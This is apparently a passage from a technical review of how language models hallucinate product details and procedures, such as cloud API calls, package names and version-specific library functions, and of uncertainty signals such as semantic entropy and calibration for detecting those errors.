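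The 92.1% is also uncertain. The judge was a small model that agreed with human reviewers on 82.5% of a sample of plans and passed only 84.8% of the plans that people considered valid. If it had been equally strict with GPT-5.6-sol, even a perfect set of plans would have scored about 85%. The judge's error rate must therefore be different for this model's plans, possibly because they are clearer, so we can't use the validation sample to estimate how accurate the 92.1% is.

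Rahmani and colleagues also tested 214 procedures from wikiHow articles created in 2026, after the release of all the models except possibly GPT-5.6-sol. They adjusted the comparison for category and number of steps. These are the average changes across 14 model configurations:

| Task | Change on the 2026 procedures, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Choose the last step | −1.4 |
| Choose a missing step | −0.5 |
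| Find the incorrect step | −0.6 |
| Put the steps in order | −8.3 |
| Write the next step | −7.5 |
| Write the full plan | −16.2 |

The paper concludes that memorisation had limited influence, because scores on the first three tasks hardly changed and the ranking of the models stayed similar. But the score for producing a full plan, which is what people asking for instructions need, fell the most. One would expect this pattern if models can recognise the right step for an unfamiliar procedure more easily than they can produce it.

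The new procedures may also be harder. Ordering got worse even though the models were given all the steps, which missing details alone can't explain. The newer goals were also shorter, averaging 7 words compared with 11, so they may have given the models less information. When the researchers adjusted for goal length instead of the number of steps, full-plan scores fell by 19.7 points, but few of the older procedures had goals short enough for a good comparison.

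Results on StepBench suggest that instructions for products are not always harder for models than other procedures. The two largest categories are Android, and computers and electronics. On average, 67% of models' full plans for Android tasks and 68% for computers and electronics were valid, compared with about 67% for all procedures. Models were also better than average at finding an incorrect step in both categories.

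So being about a product does not by itself seem to make a procedure harder. But Android is one of the most widely used operating systems, and the median article behind StepBench had about 245,000 views, so models have probably seen many of these menu names repeatedly. The results don't show how well models describe software that few people have written about.

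## What tests on software and products show

Programming offers a better test of obscure products than how-to articles do. Companies such as Amazon and Microsoft rent out storage, databases and other computing services, which programmers control by calling functions. A call gives the function's name and its arguments, the values the function needs. The companies chose the names, so many of them are arbitrary. Researchers can count how often a function appears in public code, and software can check whether a call has the right form.

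### Common and rare cloud functions

In *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) introduced CloudAPIBench, a set of 622 short Python tasks. An API, or application programming interface, is the set of functions that a product offers to other programs. Each task is an unfinished program for Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud that ends with a comment describing the next step, and the model has to write the call that does it. For example, if the next step is to add a user to a group, the right function is `add_user_to_group`.

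To estimate exposure, the researchers counted how often each function's name appeared in relevant files in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code. They called a function rare if it appeared at most 10 times, medium if it appeared 11 to 100 times, and common if it appeared more often. The StarCoder2 models trained on The Stack v2, so the counts are close to their real exposure, although the counts leave out manuals and web pages. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the counts are only a proxy. Rare functions might also be harder to call, so the researchers included functions with few and with many required arguments in each group.

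The researchers checked each answer against a stub, an empty function that accepts the same arguments as the real one. A call is valid if it fits the stub, and fails if it leaves out a required argument or adds one that doesn't exist. The stub doesn't check argument values, so a valid call can still do the wrong thing.

The table shows the share of valid calls and each model's score on HumanEval, a test of general programming. The number of tasks in each group is calculated from the published percentages.

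| Model | Common (205 tasks) | Medium (150) | Rare (267) | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2, 3 billion parameters | 84.4% | 37.3% | 11.6% | 31.4% |
| StarCoder2, 15 billion parameters | 88.8% | 57.3% | 24.7% | 44.2% |
| DeepSeekCoder, 33 billion parameters | 90.2% | 70.0% | 34.8% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 93.7% | 78.7% | 38.6% | 90.2% |

Every model did far worse on rare functions. General programming skill helped little. GPT-4o beat DeepSeekCoder by 38 percentage points on HumanEval but by only 4 on rare functions. The task called for a function call, so the models had little opportunity to abstain. Like the quiz results from Kandpal and colleagues, these figures mainly show how often a model lacked the right answer.

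GPT-4o called a nonexistent function in 53% of its failures on rare functions. It chose the right function but gave it the wrong arguments in another 34%, and it chose a different real function in the remaining 13%. The invented names can be plausible. One task included a comment about getting the latest upgrade details of a "compose deployment", and Google's CodeGemma responded with `get_latest_upgrade_details`. That name follows the usual naming convention and repeats words from the comment, but Microsoft had named the function `get_compose_deployment_upgrade_progress`.

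CloudAPIBench doesn't fully separate rarity from recency. Some of the rare functions were new, and a function with a count of zero may have been released after a model's developers collected their training data. The model can't have learned that function's name, which is a different problem from the name appearing only five times in the data.

All of these models are now old, and no one seems to have repeated the test in 2025 or 2026 with functions grouped by frequency. *Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs* (2025) introduced a benchmark of functions specific to individual Java projects, but it divides its tasks into two groups by how far into the surrounding code the call comes, not by how common the function is.

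### Looking up the right function

Jain and colleagues also tested whether documentation would help. The model wrote a first attempt, software used that attempt to search the documentation, and the model tried again with the search result in its prompt.

They first made sure the search always found the right page, and varied how much of the page the smallest StarCoder2 model received. Without documentation, 42% of the model's calls were valid. Adding the function's name raised this to 53%, and also adding a description made almost no difference. Providing the name and a list of the function's arguments raised it to 87%. The full page was only slightly better, at 89%, and was about 13 times as long as that list.

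A real search sometimes finds the wrong page, so the researchers then used one that included the right page only half the time. These are the results for GPT-4o:

| Documentation | Common | Medium | Rare | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 93.7% | 78.7% | 38.6% | 66.4% |
| Always | 54.6% | 53.3% | 47.9% | 51.4% |
| Only when triggered | 94.1% | 82.0% | 55.4% | 74.6% |

Always adding documentation helped with rare functions, but it hurt performance on common ones so much that GPT-4o would have done better overall without it. The model often followed an irrelevant page even when its first attempt had been right.

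The method in the last row uses two retrieval triggers. The first checks whether the function's name is in an index of every function the two companies offer. If it isn't, the model has invented the name, and the software retrieves documentation.

The second trigger uses the model's confidence. A function name usually consists of several tokens, and the software retrieves documentation if the model gave any of them a probability below 0.8. For example, a name whose four tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.50 scores 0.50, although the average is 0.86. The minimum is a better measure than the average because one wrong token makes the whole name wrong. The researchers ignored the arguments, since a model may give an argument a low probability simply because many values would work.

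Either condition triggered retrieval of documentation. For GPT-4o, this happened on 3% of the common functions, 9% of medium ones and 51% of rare ones. The triggers therefore picked out many of the rare functions without using frequency counts.

The two triggers also missed some errors. GPT-4o's first attempt was wrong on 61% of the rare tasks, so on at least 11% of them it made an error that triggered no retrieval. Both triggers check only the name, so neither can catch a wrong argument when the name is real and the model generates it with high confidence.

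These results depend on the setup. The researchers chose the threshold of 0.8 after seeing how the smallest StarCoder2 model did on the same benchmark, so it may work less well elsewhere. They also made the search deliberately poor. With that small model, always adding documentation stopped hurting performance on common functions once the search was right more than 80% of the time. A current model with a better search engine might lose much less performance.

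### Invented package names

Programmers also rely on packages, which are bundles of code that other people wrote. They install packages by name from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. If a model recommends a package that doesn't exist, an attacker can register the name and upload malware for the next person who follows the advice. This attack is called slopsquatting.

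Joseph Spracklen and colleagues tested 16 models from 2023 and 2024 and found that 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026. In the revised results from November, the share of package mentions that were invented ranged from 3.6% (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 5.0% (GPT-5.4-mini). The one open-weight model, DeepSeek V3.2, was at 4.8%, so the large gap between open and commercial models had disappeared, at least among strong models. But the lowest rate had hardly changed, since the best model of 2024 had already reached 3.6%.

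These percentages are shares of all packages mentioned, including real ones, and can't be compared with hallucination rates on quiz questions. The five models were not the strongest of 2026, and neither Claude model used extended thinking.

Some packages have one name for installing and another for importing. For example, programmers install OpenCV as `opencv-python` but import it as `cv2`. A simple check would count the import name as an invented package, so Churilov removed such cases. He counted a name as absent only if two methods failed to find it in the registry on two occasions at least 12 hours apart.

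Another mistake is to count modules that come with Python, such as `math` and `json`, as inventions. They appear in no registry because nobody needs to install them. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, found that this mistake overstated the rate for Python by up to 9.4 percentage points. Churilov checked for it and found none of these modules among the suspected inventions.

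All five of Churilov's models invented the same 104 package names, 54 of which were one character away from a real package's name. Independent random guesses would almost never agree so often. Churilov suggests that the models may have learned from the same tutorials, which refer to packages by informal names, or may have applied naming conventions too widely. For instance, `@ember/service` looks like an npm package name, but that module comes only inside Ember's main package.

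Slopsquatting seems to be uncommon so far. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 had been registered within about six months, at least one of them with malware. Some of the other registrations may belong to researchers or people protecting the names.

It is less clear whether rarity or recency explains the invented packages. The questions came from the programming site Stack Overflow or were written by a model, and each group had two sets, with labels that probably stand for "all time" and "last year". On the Stack Overflow questions, 2.3% of the packages were invented in the "all time" set and 3.1% in the "last year" set. On the model-written questions, the figures were 4.8% and 5.4%. All five models did worse on the "last year" set in both groups.

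If that reading of the labels is right, newer topics led to slightly more inventions. But Spracklen and colleagues released the questions in January 2025, and the models came out between October 2025 and March 2026, so the topics were probably no longer new when the models trained on them. A more likely explanation is that people had written less about the newer topics, which would make this an effect of rarity. This is a guess, because neither study measured the models' exposure to the topics. The difference between the Stack Overflow questions and the model-written ones was much larger than the difference between newer and older topics.

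A model can invent a package even when the request, such as one for a program that resizes photos, leaves it free to pick a famous one. Questions that contain a false name are riskier. When Djire and colleagues put invented package names into their prompts, the share of inventions rose by up to 45 percentage points and reached 81% to 95% for Ruby. They tested only small open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, but the result fits Jung and Gonen's finding that models often explain a nonexistent concept if the question implies that it exists. Under ordinary prompts, retrieval lowered the rate of inventions in only 18 of 32 combinations of model and language.

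### Details that change between versions

Even a famous product has details that are correct for only one version. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy, three of the most widely used Python libraries (collections of reusable functions). It compared stable functions, which stayed the same in every version covered, with changing functions, which the developers had added, removed or altered. The models completed function calls in real programs, named functions from descriptions and listed functions' arguments from memory. They could not use tools or reason before answering.

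These are average scores out of 100 for the best model from each company in the ranking, with GPT-5.5 added:

| Model | Stable functions | Changing functions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | 80.2 | 68.9 |

Scores on stable functions were about the same for every version. Scores on changing functions were nearly the same as those on stable functions for old versions, but fell towards the newest. According to Cipollone and colleagues, the drop was not because the newest versions came out close to the end of the models' training data. Three of the models scored higher when allowed to reason, but the gap between stable and changing functions still widened at the same rate.

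A possible explanation is overshadowing, since examples of a function's older form have had years to accumulate and may outnumber those of the newer form. But the researchers didn't count the examples, and newly added functions may also be more specialised. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark, LibEvolutionEval, on which accuracy also fell for recent versions with little coverage in the training data.

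Stating the version in the prompt changed some of the models' answers but left accuracy about the same. Describing what the missing function should do, without naming it, however, raised accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points. So the models benefited from a clearer question but mostly lacked the knowledge to tell the versions apart.

Many of the arguments that models got wrong were correct for another version of the software. When GPT-5.5 listed the arguments of PyTorch functions that had changed, 87% were right for the version in question, 6% belonged to a different version, and 7% appeared in no recorded version. When choosing a function, models very rarely picked one from the wrong version. They more often picked the wrong function from the right version or invented one.

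Models have even more trouble with products that change faster. *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* (Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 model-written programs, mostly for frameworks such as LangChain, which developers use to build AI applications. In 84 of the programs, it found at least one error in the import lines, which tell Python where to find each component.

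| Type of error | Number |
|---|---|
| Real component, wrong location | 93 |
| Import line missing | 79 |
| Component or library doesn't exist | 28 |
| Out-of-date component | 17 |
| Import line not needed | 11 |

Wrong locations were over three times as common as inventions. In one example, ChatGPT imported a tool for reading PDF files from `langchain.document_loaders`, but in recent versions the tool is in `langchain_community.document_loaders`. The 84% isn't typical of programming, because the researchers chose frameworks that change often. Some of the errors also have little to do with rare knowledge. A missing import line, for instance, may be an oversight.

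In a second experiment with 300 tasks, Majdoub and colleagues gave current documentation and an automatic check of the finished code to five models, including GPT-5. Library errors fell by 38% to 55%. But models can still make mistakes when they have access to the right information. *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025) describes a coding assistant that could search the web but still failed to call one mathematical function correctly. The correct call depended on whether the specified version of PyTorch already had a module named `torch.special`.

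Questions about popular software can also be harder to answer. *AgentLTL* (2026) tested three models as agents on code repositories. Their answers were correct 52% of the time for little-known repositories but only 24% of the time for popular ones. The paper attributes this gap to well-known libraries containing more names and being harder to search. The agents could read files, so the result is weak evidence of what the models remembered, but it shows that a product's popularity is a poor measure of how hard questions about it are.

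### True instructions with the wrong scope

An instruction can be false for its reader even when every feature it names is real. In *DOGBENCH*, Liu, Silva and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of error in user documentation. They gave seven AI agents the files of open-source projects and asked them to update the documentation after a change to the software or a report of missing information. The agents could read the project's code but could not access the internet.

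The researchers audited 1,267 of the resulting edits. Only 6.1% contained fabricated content, such as an option that didn't exist, but 36.6% contained technical inaccuracies, meaning false descriptions of real features. 45.5% left out a decision, step or check that the reader would need to finish the task, and 21.0% omitted a prerequisite, such as a permission or a required version.

One of the inaccuracies concerned Helm, a program for installing and updating software on groups of servers. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that Helm 4 uses a method called Server-Side Apply by default for both installations and upgrades. This is true of new installations, but software first installed with Helm 3 keeps using the older method after an upgrade unless the user switches it. The agent explained this later in the same edit, but a reader who stopped at the opening statement would have learned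 the wrong default.

Such a mistake is harder to spot than an invented option, which normally produces an error message. Following the Helm advice produces no error because the upgrade still runs, though with a different method from the one the user expects. An index of valid names, like the one in CloudAPIBench, wouldn't catch the mistake, because Server-Side Apply is a real feature.

Checking the documentation may not help either. A hurried reader could find a sentence confirming that Server-Side Apply is the default and take this as proof. They would notice the mistake only if they knew that the rule has an exception and that their own software was first installed with Helm 3. A model's confidence may be misleading too, because the statement is true in the case new users are most likely to encounter.

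Out-of-date instructions can be equally hard to notice. A deprecated function still works, but its developers want people to stop using it. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) scored models on tasks where both a current and a deprecated function would run, so running the code would not reveal which kind a model had used. The best of its customised models solved 27% of the tasks when only current functions counted, and 32% when deprecated ones counted too.

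Liu and colleagues also looked for the causes. In 33.1% of the cases, the agent had not examined the decisive evidence and had made a plausible assumption instead. In 26.3%, it had misread partial evidence or generalized from one case. These agents had the relevant files available, so their mistakes were not simply failures of memory.

That may be why familiarity made little difference. Four agents scored between 0.3 and 3.7 points lower on changes made after their models' training data ended, but these differences could be due to chance. Six of the seven agents scored slightly higher on little-known projects than on popular ones. A chatbot answering from its weights has no code to read, so rarity may affect its accuracy much more.

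Two of the researchers work for Promptless, a company that builds documentation agents. The audit's categories also overlap somewhat. Liu and colleagues counted the Helm statement as an inaccuracy but acknowledge that it could reasonably count as a hallucination. It was one, since the agent presented it as fact. The 6.1% therefore covers only the most obvious hallucinations.

### Household products and screens

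There is much less evidence about physical products. Chang and colleagues, who ran the largest test of everyday procedures, left out instructions tied to one company or brand. In *Lost in Instructions*, Reddy, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) studied how blind people use AI tools and manuals to assemble, operate and repair household products. They interviewed 15 people and then watched participants attempt tasks with instructions that AI tools had rewritten from the manual. No participant finished a task without help, and participants completed fewer than half of the steps correctly.

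Some of the guidance was false. In one example, a user photographed an assembly manual and asked about two parts. ChatGPT wrongly described one as a rectangular frame and the other as a metal mesh. Be My AI, an app for blind people, said only that one part was similar to the other.

The study is good evidence that AI instructions can fail people in practice, but it doesn't measure hallucination. The manuals relied on diagrams, and an accurate instruction to line up two parts by their appearance would still be useless to someone who can't see them. The tools were also interpreting a document they had been given, so many of their errors were departures from that document rather than the result of gaps in parametric knowledge. The study also doesn't compare common products with rare ones.

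Agents that operate software through its screen make similar errors. In *HalluClear*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) sorted these agents' failures into eight types, four errors of perception and four of reasoning. An agent may, for example, see a button that isn't there, misunderstand what a real button does, or invent a fact about the program. The researchers judged each action by what a human expert could have known from the same screen, so they didn't fault an agent for missing something the screen didn't show.

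They also tested how well agents could find a named item on a screen. Before extra training, the agent UI-TARS-1.5-7B succeeded 87% of the time on ordinary mobile, desktop and web screens, but 44% of the time on a set that included specialised programs for design, science and engineering. Unfamiliar software may account for part of this difference, but specialised programs also tend to have smaller and more crowded controls. After training on about 9,000 examples intended to reduce hallucinations, the agent's success rate on the set with specialised programs rose to 49%.

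An agent can look at the screen, but a chatbot describing a phone's settings often has to rely on what it learned in training. Neither study measured how often a chatbot gives a false menu path for a device, or whether it does so more often for obscure devices. The closest evidence comes from Rahmani and colleagues, whose models did about as well on Android procedures as on others, but Android is not an obscure system.

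### Are rare procedures the worst case?

The results for cloud functions are strong evidence that models make more errors on rare product details. None of these studies tests whether models hallucinate most on rare procedures, which would require comparing procedures with single facts that appeared equally often in the training data.

Published error rates for single facts and package names are not directly comparable, because SimpleQA mostly asks about things few people know, whereas many of the packages a model recommends are very well known. Leading models from late 2025 answered more than a quarter of the SimpleQA questions wrongly, while at most 5% of the packages in Churilov's test were invented.

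Comparing how quickly accuracy rises with exposure is a slightly better test, and it suggests the opposite. GPT-4o's share of valid calls rose from 39% for functions that appeared at most 10 times to 94% for those that appeared more than 100 times. BLOOM's accuracy on TriviaQA rose only about 30 percentage points with a thousandfold increase in relevant documents. Accuracy seems to rise faster with exposure for product details than for trivia. However, the two studies tested different models and measured exposure differently. Some of the rare functions may also have been too new for GPT-4o to have seen.

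CloudAPIBench allows one comparison at equal exposure, between naming the right function and writing a valid call. On the 267 rare tasks, GPT-4o wrote a valid call in 103 (39%). According to the published breakdown of its errors, it chose the right function but the wrong arguments in another 55, so it named the right function in 59% of the tasks. The larger StarCoder2 model named the right function in 50% and wrote a valid call in 25%.

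A complete call was clearly harder to get right than the function's name alone, even though the function was equally rare in both cases. This would be expected if errors accumulate across the details of a call, so it doesn't show that each detail is harder to recall when it belongs to a procedure. A single call also has no sequence of steps, so it tests only part of what makes a procedure difficult.

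A direct test would use products whose exposure counts in the training data are known. Researchers could ask a model for each detail of a procedure separately, then for the whole procedure, and check whether it gets the whole procedure wrong more often than its errors on the separate details would predict. To test whether procedures are the worst case, and not just harder than their parts, researchers would also need questions about people or places with the same exposure counts.

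## Uncertainty signals in the model's output

A false menu path can read as smoothly as a true one, but the model may have nearly produced a different one. Software can look for signs of this in the probability of each token, the gap between the two likeliest tokens, the agreement among repeated answers, and the confidence stated in the output. These signals can be measured without knowing the right answer, but they show how strongly the model favours its answer, not whether the answer is true.

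### Four signals and the access they need

Suppose someone asks where a small drawing program keeps its grid setting, and the reply begins "Open the View menu". If the model gave "View" a probability of 0.50 at that point, the token probability of the menu's name is 0.50. If a name has several tokens, its probability is the product of their probabilities. This product shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 have a product of 0.36 and a geometric mean of 0.60.

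The gap between the chosen token's probability and the runner-up's shows whether the chosen token had a close rival. If the model chooses "View" with a probability of 0.50 and "Edit" had 0.45, the gap is 0.05. If the runner-up had 0.02 instead, and dozens of other tokens shared the rest, the gap is 0.48. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) used a similar measure as a training reward, which improved calibration on arithmetic and multiple-choice questions.

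To measure agreement, software collects several answers to the same question and compares them. The temperature has to be above 0, or the answers will all be the same. Stated confidence is the simplest signal to collect. It is a number the model gives with its answer when prompted, such as "Confidence: 78%".

| Signal | Access needed | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | The probability of each token in the answer | One |
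| Gap between the two likeliest tokens | The probabilities of the top two tokens at each position | One |
| Agreement | Text only, plus a way to compare meanings | Several, often ten |
| Stated confidence | Text only | One |

Many commercial services hide token probabilities, as Wang and Zhang (2026) note in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*. They also warn that a model's stated confidence may reflect a style of speaking learned in training. When probabilities are hidden, a user can run the answer through a separate open model and read that model's probabilities. But *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this measures the second model's uncertainty, and the second model may know more or less about the product than the first.

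### Semantic entropy

Comparing answers word for word exaggerates disagreement, because "It's in the View menu" and "Open View" give the same location. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore grouped answers by meaning first. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which another language model judges. Semantic entropy is then

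SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

where P(c) is the probability of group c. The full version adds up the model's probabilities for the answers in each group. A simpler version, which works without token probabilities and performed about as well, uses each group's share of the answers.

Suppose ten answers to "Where is this setting?" include four for the View menu, three for Preferences, two for a right-click menu and one for Tools. The semantic entropy is

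−(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.37 + 0.36 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 1.28 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithms are natural. Ten identical answers form one group with a share of 1, and ln 1 is 0, so their entropy is 0. Ten different answers give ln 10, or about 2.30. Entropy also captures more than the share of the most common answer. If four answers named the View menu and the other six all differed, that share would still be 40%, but the entropy would rise to 1.75.

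### The first tests

Researchers usually score these signals by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC ignores calibration, so a model that assigns 99% confidence to its right answers and 98% to its wrong ones would score 1.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. In one experiment, a model answered a question and was then asked whether its answer was "True" or "False". Its confidence was the probability it gave to "True", written P(True). Without worked examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Twenty examples improved its calibration. Showing the model five of its own answers to the same question helped it judge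 short answers, but helped less with code.

In one experiment, researchers trained language models to predict, before answering, whether they would be right. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each training question to measure how often the model was right. After training on trivia alone, the largest model's predictions had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions but 0.69 on writing Python functions. Training on several kinds of task, including Python functions, raised the AUROC for Python to 0.88. A predictor trained on quiz questions may therefore be poor at predicting whether a model will get product instructions right.

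Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six open models and five sets of questions, drawing ten answers per question. Its average AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.70 for P(True) and 0.69 for ordinary entropy, which treats different wordings as different answers. The method is meant to detect what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. They did not expect it to catch errors that a model repeats consistently.

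### After post-training and with reasoning

Before post-training, agreement among a model's answers is a good guide to accuracy. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) ran more than 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics, drawing 50 answers to each question. Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly. If about 70% of a model's answers to a question agreed in meaning, the shared answer was right about 70% of the time. This held even for models with under a billion parameters.

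Post-trained models were often overconfident, and a comparison of three versions of Mistral 7B suggests that preference training is responsible. The base model and a version with supervised fine-tuning were fairly well calibrated, but a version further trained on people's preferences was much worse. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning penalise a model for misplacing probability, whereas preference training rewards the replies people like. The chat format may add to the problem. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that post-trained models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

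Developers can reverse some of this damage. Kadavath and colleagues largely corrected one post-trained model's calibration by raising its temperature to 2.5. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), supervised fine-tuning of Qwen3 models on their own correct answers reduced the average difference between confidence and accuracy to 0.034, compared with 0.135 for a version with more reinforcement learning.

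Reasoning changes which signal works best. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three open reasoning models on 17 tasks, most of them multiple-choice. These are the average AUROC scores:

| Signal | Mathematics | Science and engineering | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one answer | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
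| Stated confidence, eight answers | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement, eight answers | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Both signals, two answers | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |

The combined score averages agreement and stated confidence. If two answers agree and their stated confidences are 90% and 80%, the score is (1 + 0.85)/2, or about 0.93. If they disagree, agreement is 0.5 and the score can't exceed 0.75. Scoring two answers this way worked better than scoring eight on either signal alone. Wang and Zhang compared 24 text-only methods on four models and likewise found that combinations usually did well, though no method was best everywhere.

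Reasoning can also make wrong answers more alike. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) isolates the effect of reasoning by using Qwen3, which can run with or without it on the same weights. In all ten comparisons, reasoning increased the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem would match. For the 32-billion-parameter model on one set of mathematics problems, the chance rose from 30% to 49%. In the 8-billion-parameter model, a high token probability was a sign of a right answer with reasoning off but of a wrong one with reasoning on, so a threshold chosen in one mode could mislead in the other. These problems were mathematics and multiple-choice questions, so the effect on recall of rare facts is unknown.

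The prompt used to measure token probability can determine whether it looks better or worse than stated confidence, even for the same answers. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) scored the same answers from five open models after different prompts. Token probability had an average AUROC of 0.568 after the bare question and 0.757 after the prompt that had produced the answer. Stated confidence scored 0.702, between the two. Software should therefore record token probabilities as the model writes the answer, rather than reconstruct them later from a shorter prompt.

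All these comparisons used models that are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and none covered product instructions.

### Finding the doubtful step

A single score for a long answer can hide the error that matters. Suppose a ten-step answer has 150 tokens, of which 149 have a probability of 0.98 and one, a menu name, has a probability of 0.30. The model would usually have produced something else in place of that name. Yet the geometric mean of the token probabilities is 0.972, compared with 0.980 if the menu name had also had a probability of 0.98. No practical threshold would separate the two answers.

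Taking the worst value solves this problem. Jain and colleagues did this with a trigger based on the least probable token in a function's name. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) describes a similar score for any stretch of text, the highest entropy of any of its tokens. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) combines the average with the maximum. On eight question-answering benchmarks, this score, computed from a single answer, was statistically level with methods that need many answers.

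The most uncertain token in a set of instructions may be harmless. A model might give "Click" a lower probability than the name of an invented menu, because "Select" would work as well. An uncertainty score is more useful if software first picks out the details that could be false, such as menu names, options and values, and scores each one separately.

Another approach splits the answer into claims and compares each with fresh answers to the original question. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues tested several versions of this in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), partly on 400 questions about science and geography. The simplest method averages the probability that each fresh answer implies the claim, and did at least as well as more complex ones. If only one of five fresh answers clearly supports "Guides is in the View menu", that claim scores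 about 0.2, whatever the other claims score. Scoring claims generally worked better than scoring sentences, which makes sense for instructions, where one sentence may name a menu, an entry and a checkbox. Removing low-scoring claims also made the answers more accurate.

The choice of formula affects whether invented steps can be detected. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) sorts 25 fresh answers by whether they support a claim, contradict it or leave it open, then computes the entropy of the three groups. If none of the 25 mentions an invented step, they all leave it open and the entropy is 0, the same as if all 25 had supported it. The average used by Bouchard and colleagues would be close to 0 for the invented step and close to 1 for the supported one.

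Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who were in Wikipedia but had little other coverage online, then labelled 150 claims by hand. They turned each claim into questions, drew three new answers to each question, and computed the semantic entropy of these answers together with the original claim. This separated true claims from false ones better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true. It also had a higher AUROC than a version of P(True), although P(True) was slightly better at choosing which claims to keep once more than a fifth had been rejected.

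When applied to instructions, this method could produce questions that take an error for granted. If step three mentions a panel that doesn't exist, a question about step four might ask which button to press in that panel. The model may then invent a button, just as the models in Jung and Gonen's tests often invented details when a question implied that a false concept was real.

In code, researchers can mark exactly where an error lies. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) takes a faulty program, finds a minimal repair and labels the tokens that the repair changes. In one program by GPT-4o, the only wrong token was `>=`. Researchers could mark errors in instructions the same way, by finding the smallest edit that makes the instructions work. They could then check whether the details the model had low confidence in are the ones that needed editing.

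Scores for separate steps are hard to combine into a score for the whole procedure, because errors in different steps are often related. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, show that confidence can be well calibrated at every step without indicating how likely the whole task is to succeed. They also tested four models as agents on tasks of up to 50 steps, and found that the agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the step number alone. Agents get feedback as they work, so a chatbot writing instructions may behave differently.

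### Disagreement without a knowledge gap

Answers can vary because the model lacks the fact, because it can phrase the fact in several ways, or because several answers are right. Grouping answers by meaning deals with most differences in wording, but it sometimes fails. When Farquhar and colleagues asked for the launch date of a television service, some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others just 1998. The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the method put them in separate groups and wrongly indicated uncertainty. "It's in Settings" and "It's under Settings, then Privacy" would probably be separated for the same reason.

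Grouping does not help when there are several right answers. Kadavath and colleagues mention the example of asking for a composite number between 1 and 100. Ten different correct replies would have an entropy of 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten answers. Many software questions also have several right answers, because a menu, a keyboard shortcut and a right-click may all open the same window. If five answers give a real menu and five give a working shortcut, the entropy is 0.69 nats, the same as if five gave a real menu and five gave an invented one.

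Statisticians call uncertainty epistemic if more information could remove it, and aleatoric if it comes from variation in the thing itself. Farquhar and colleagues did not try to separate the two. Asking a narrower question, such as one only about the menu path in a named version, can help tell them apart. If the answers then agree, the earlier variation probably came from valid alternatives. If they still vary widely, missing knowledge is more likely. The test is imperfect because naming the version did little to improve accuracy in the experiments by Cipollone and colleagues.

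### Inventing the same thing every time

The most serious failure of agreement occurs when a model repeats one false answer. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, drew 15 extra answers to each question at a temperature of 0.5. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the model's original wrong answer. They then measured how well different signals separated right answers from each type of error. These are the ranges of AUROC across four models and two sets of science and trivia questions:

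| Signal | Errors that varied | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.36 to 0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65 to 0.86 | 0.46 to 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67 to 0.85 | 0.53 to 0.75 |

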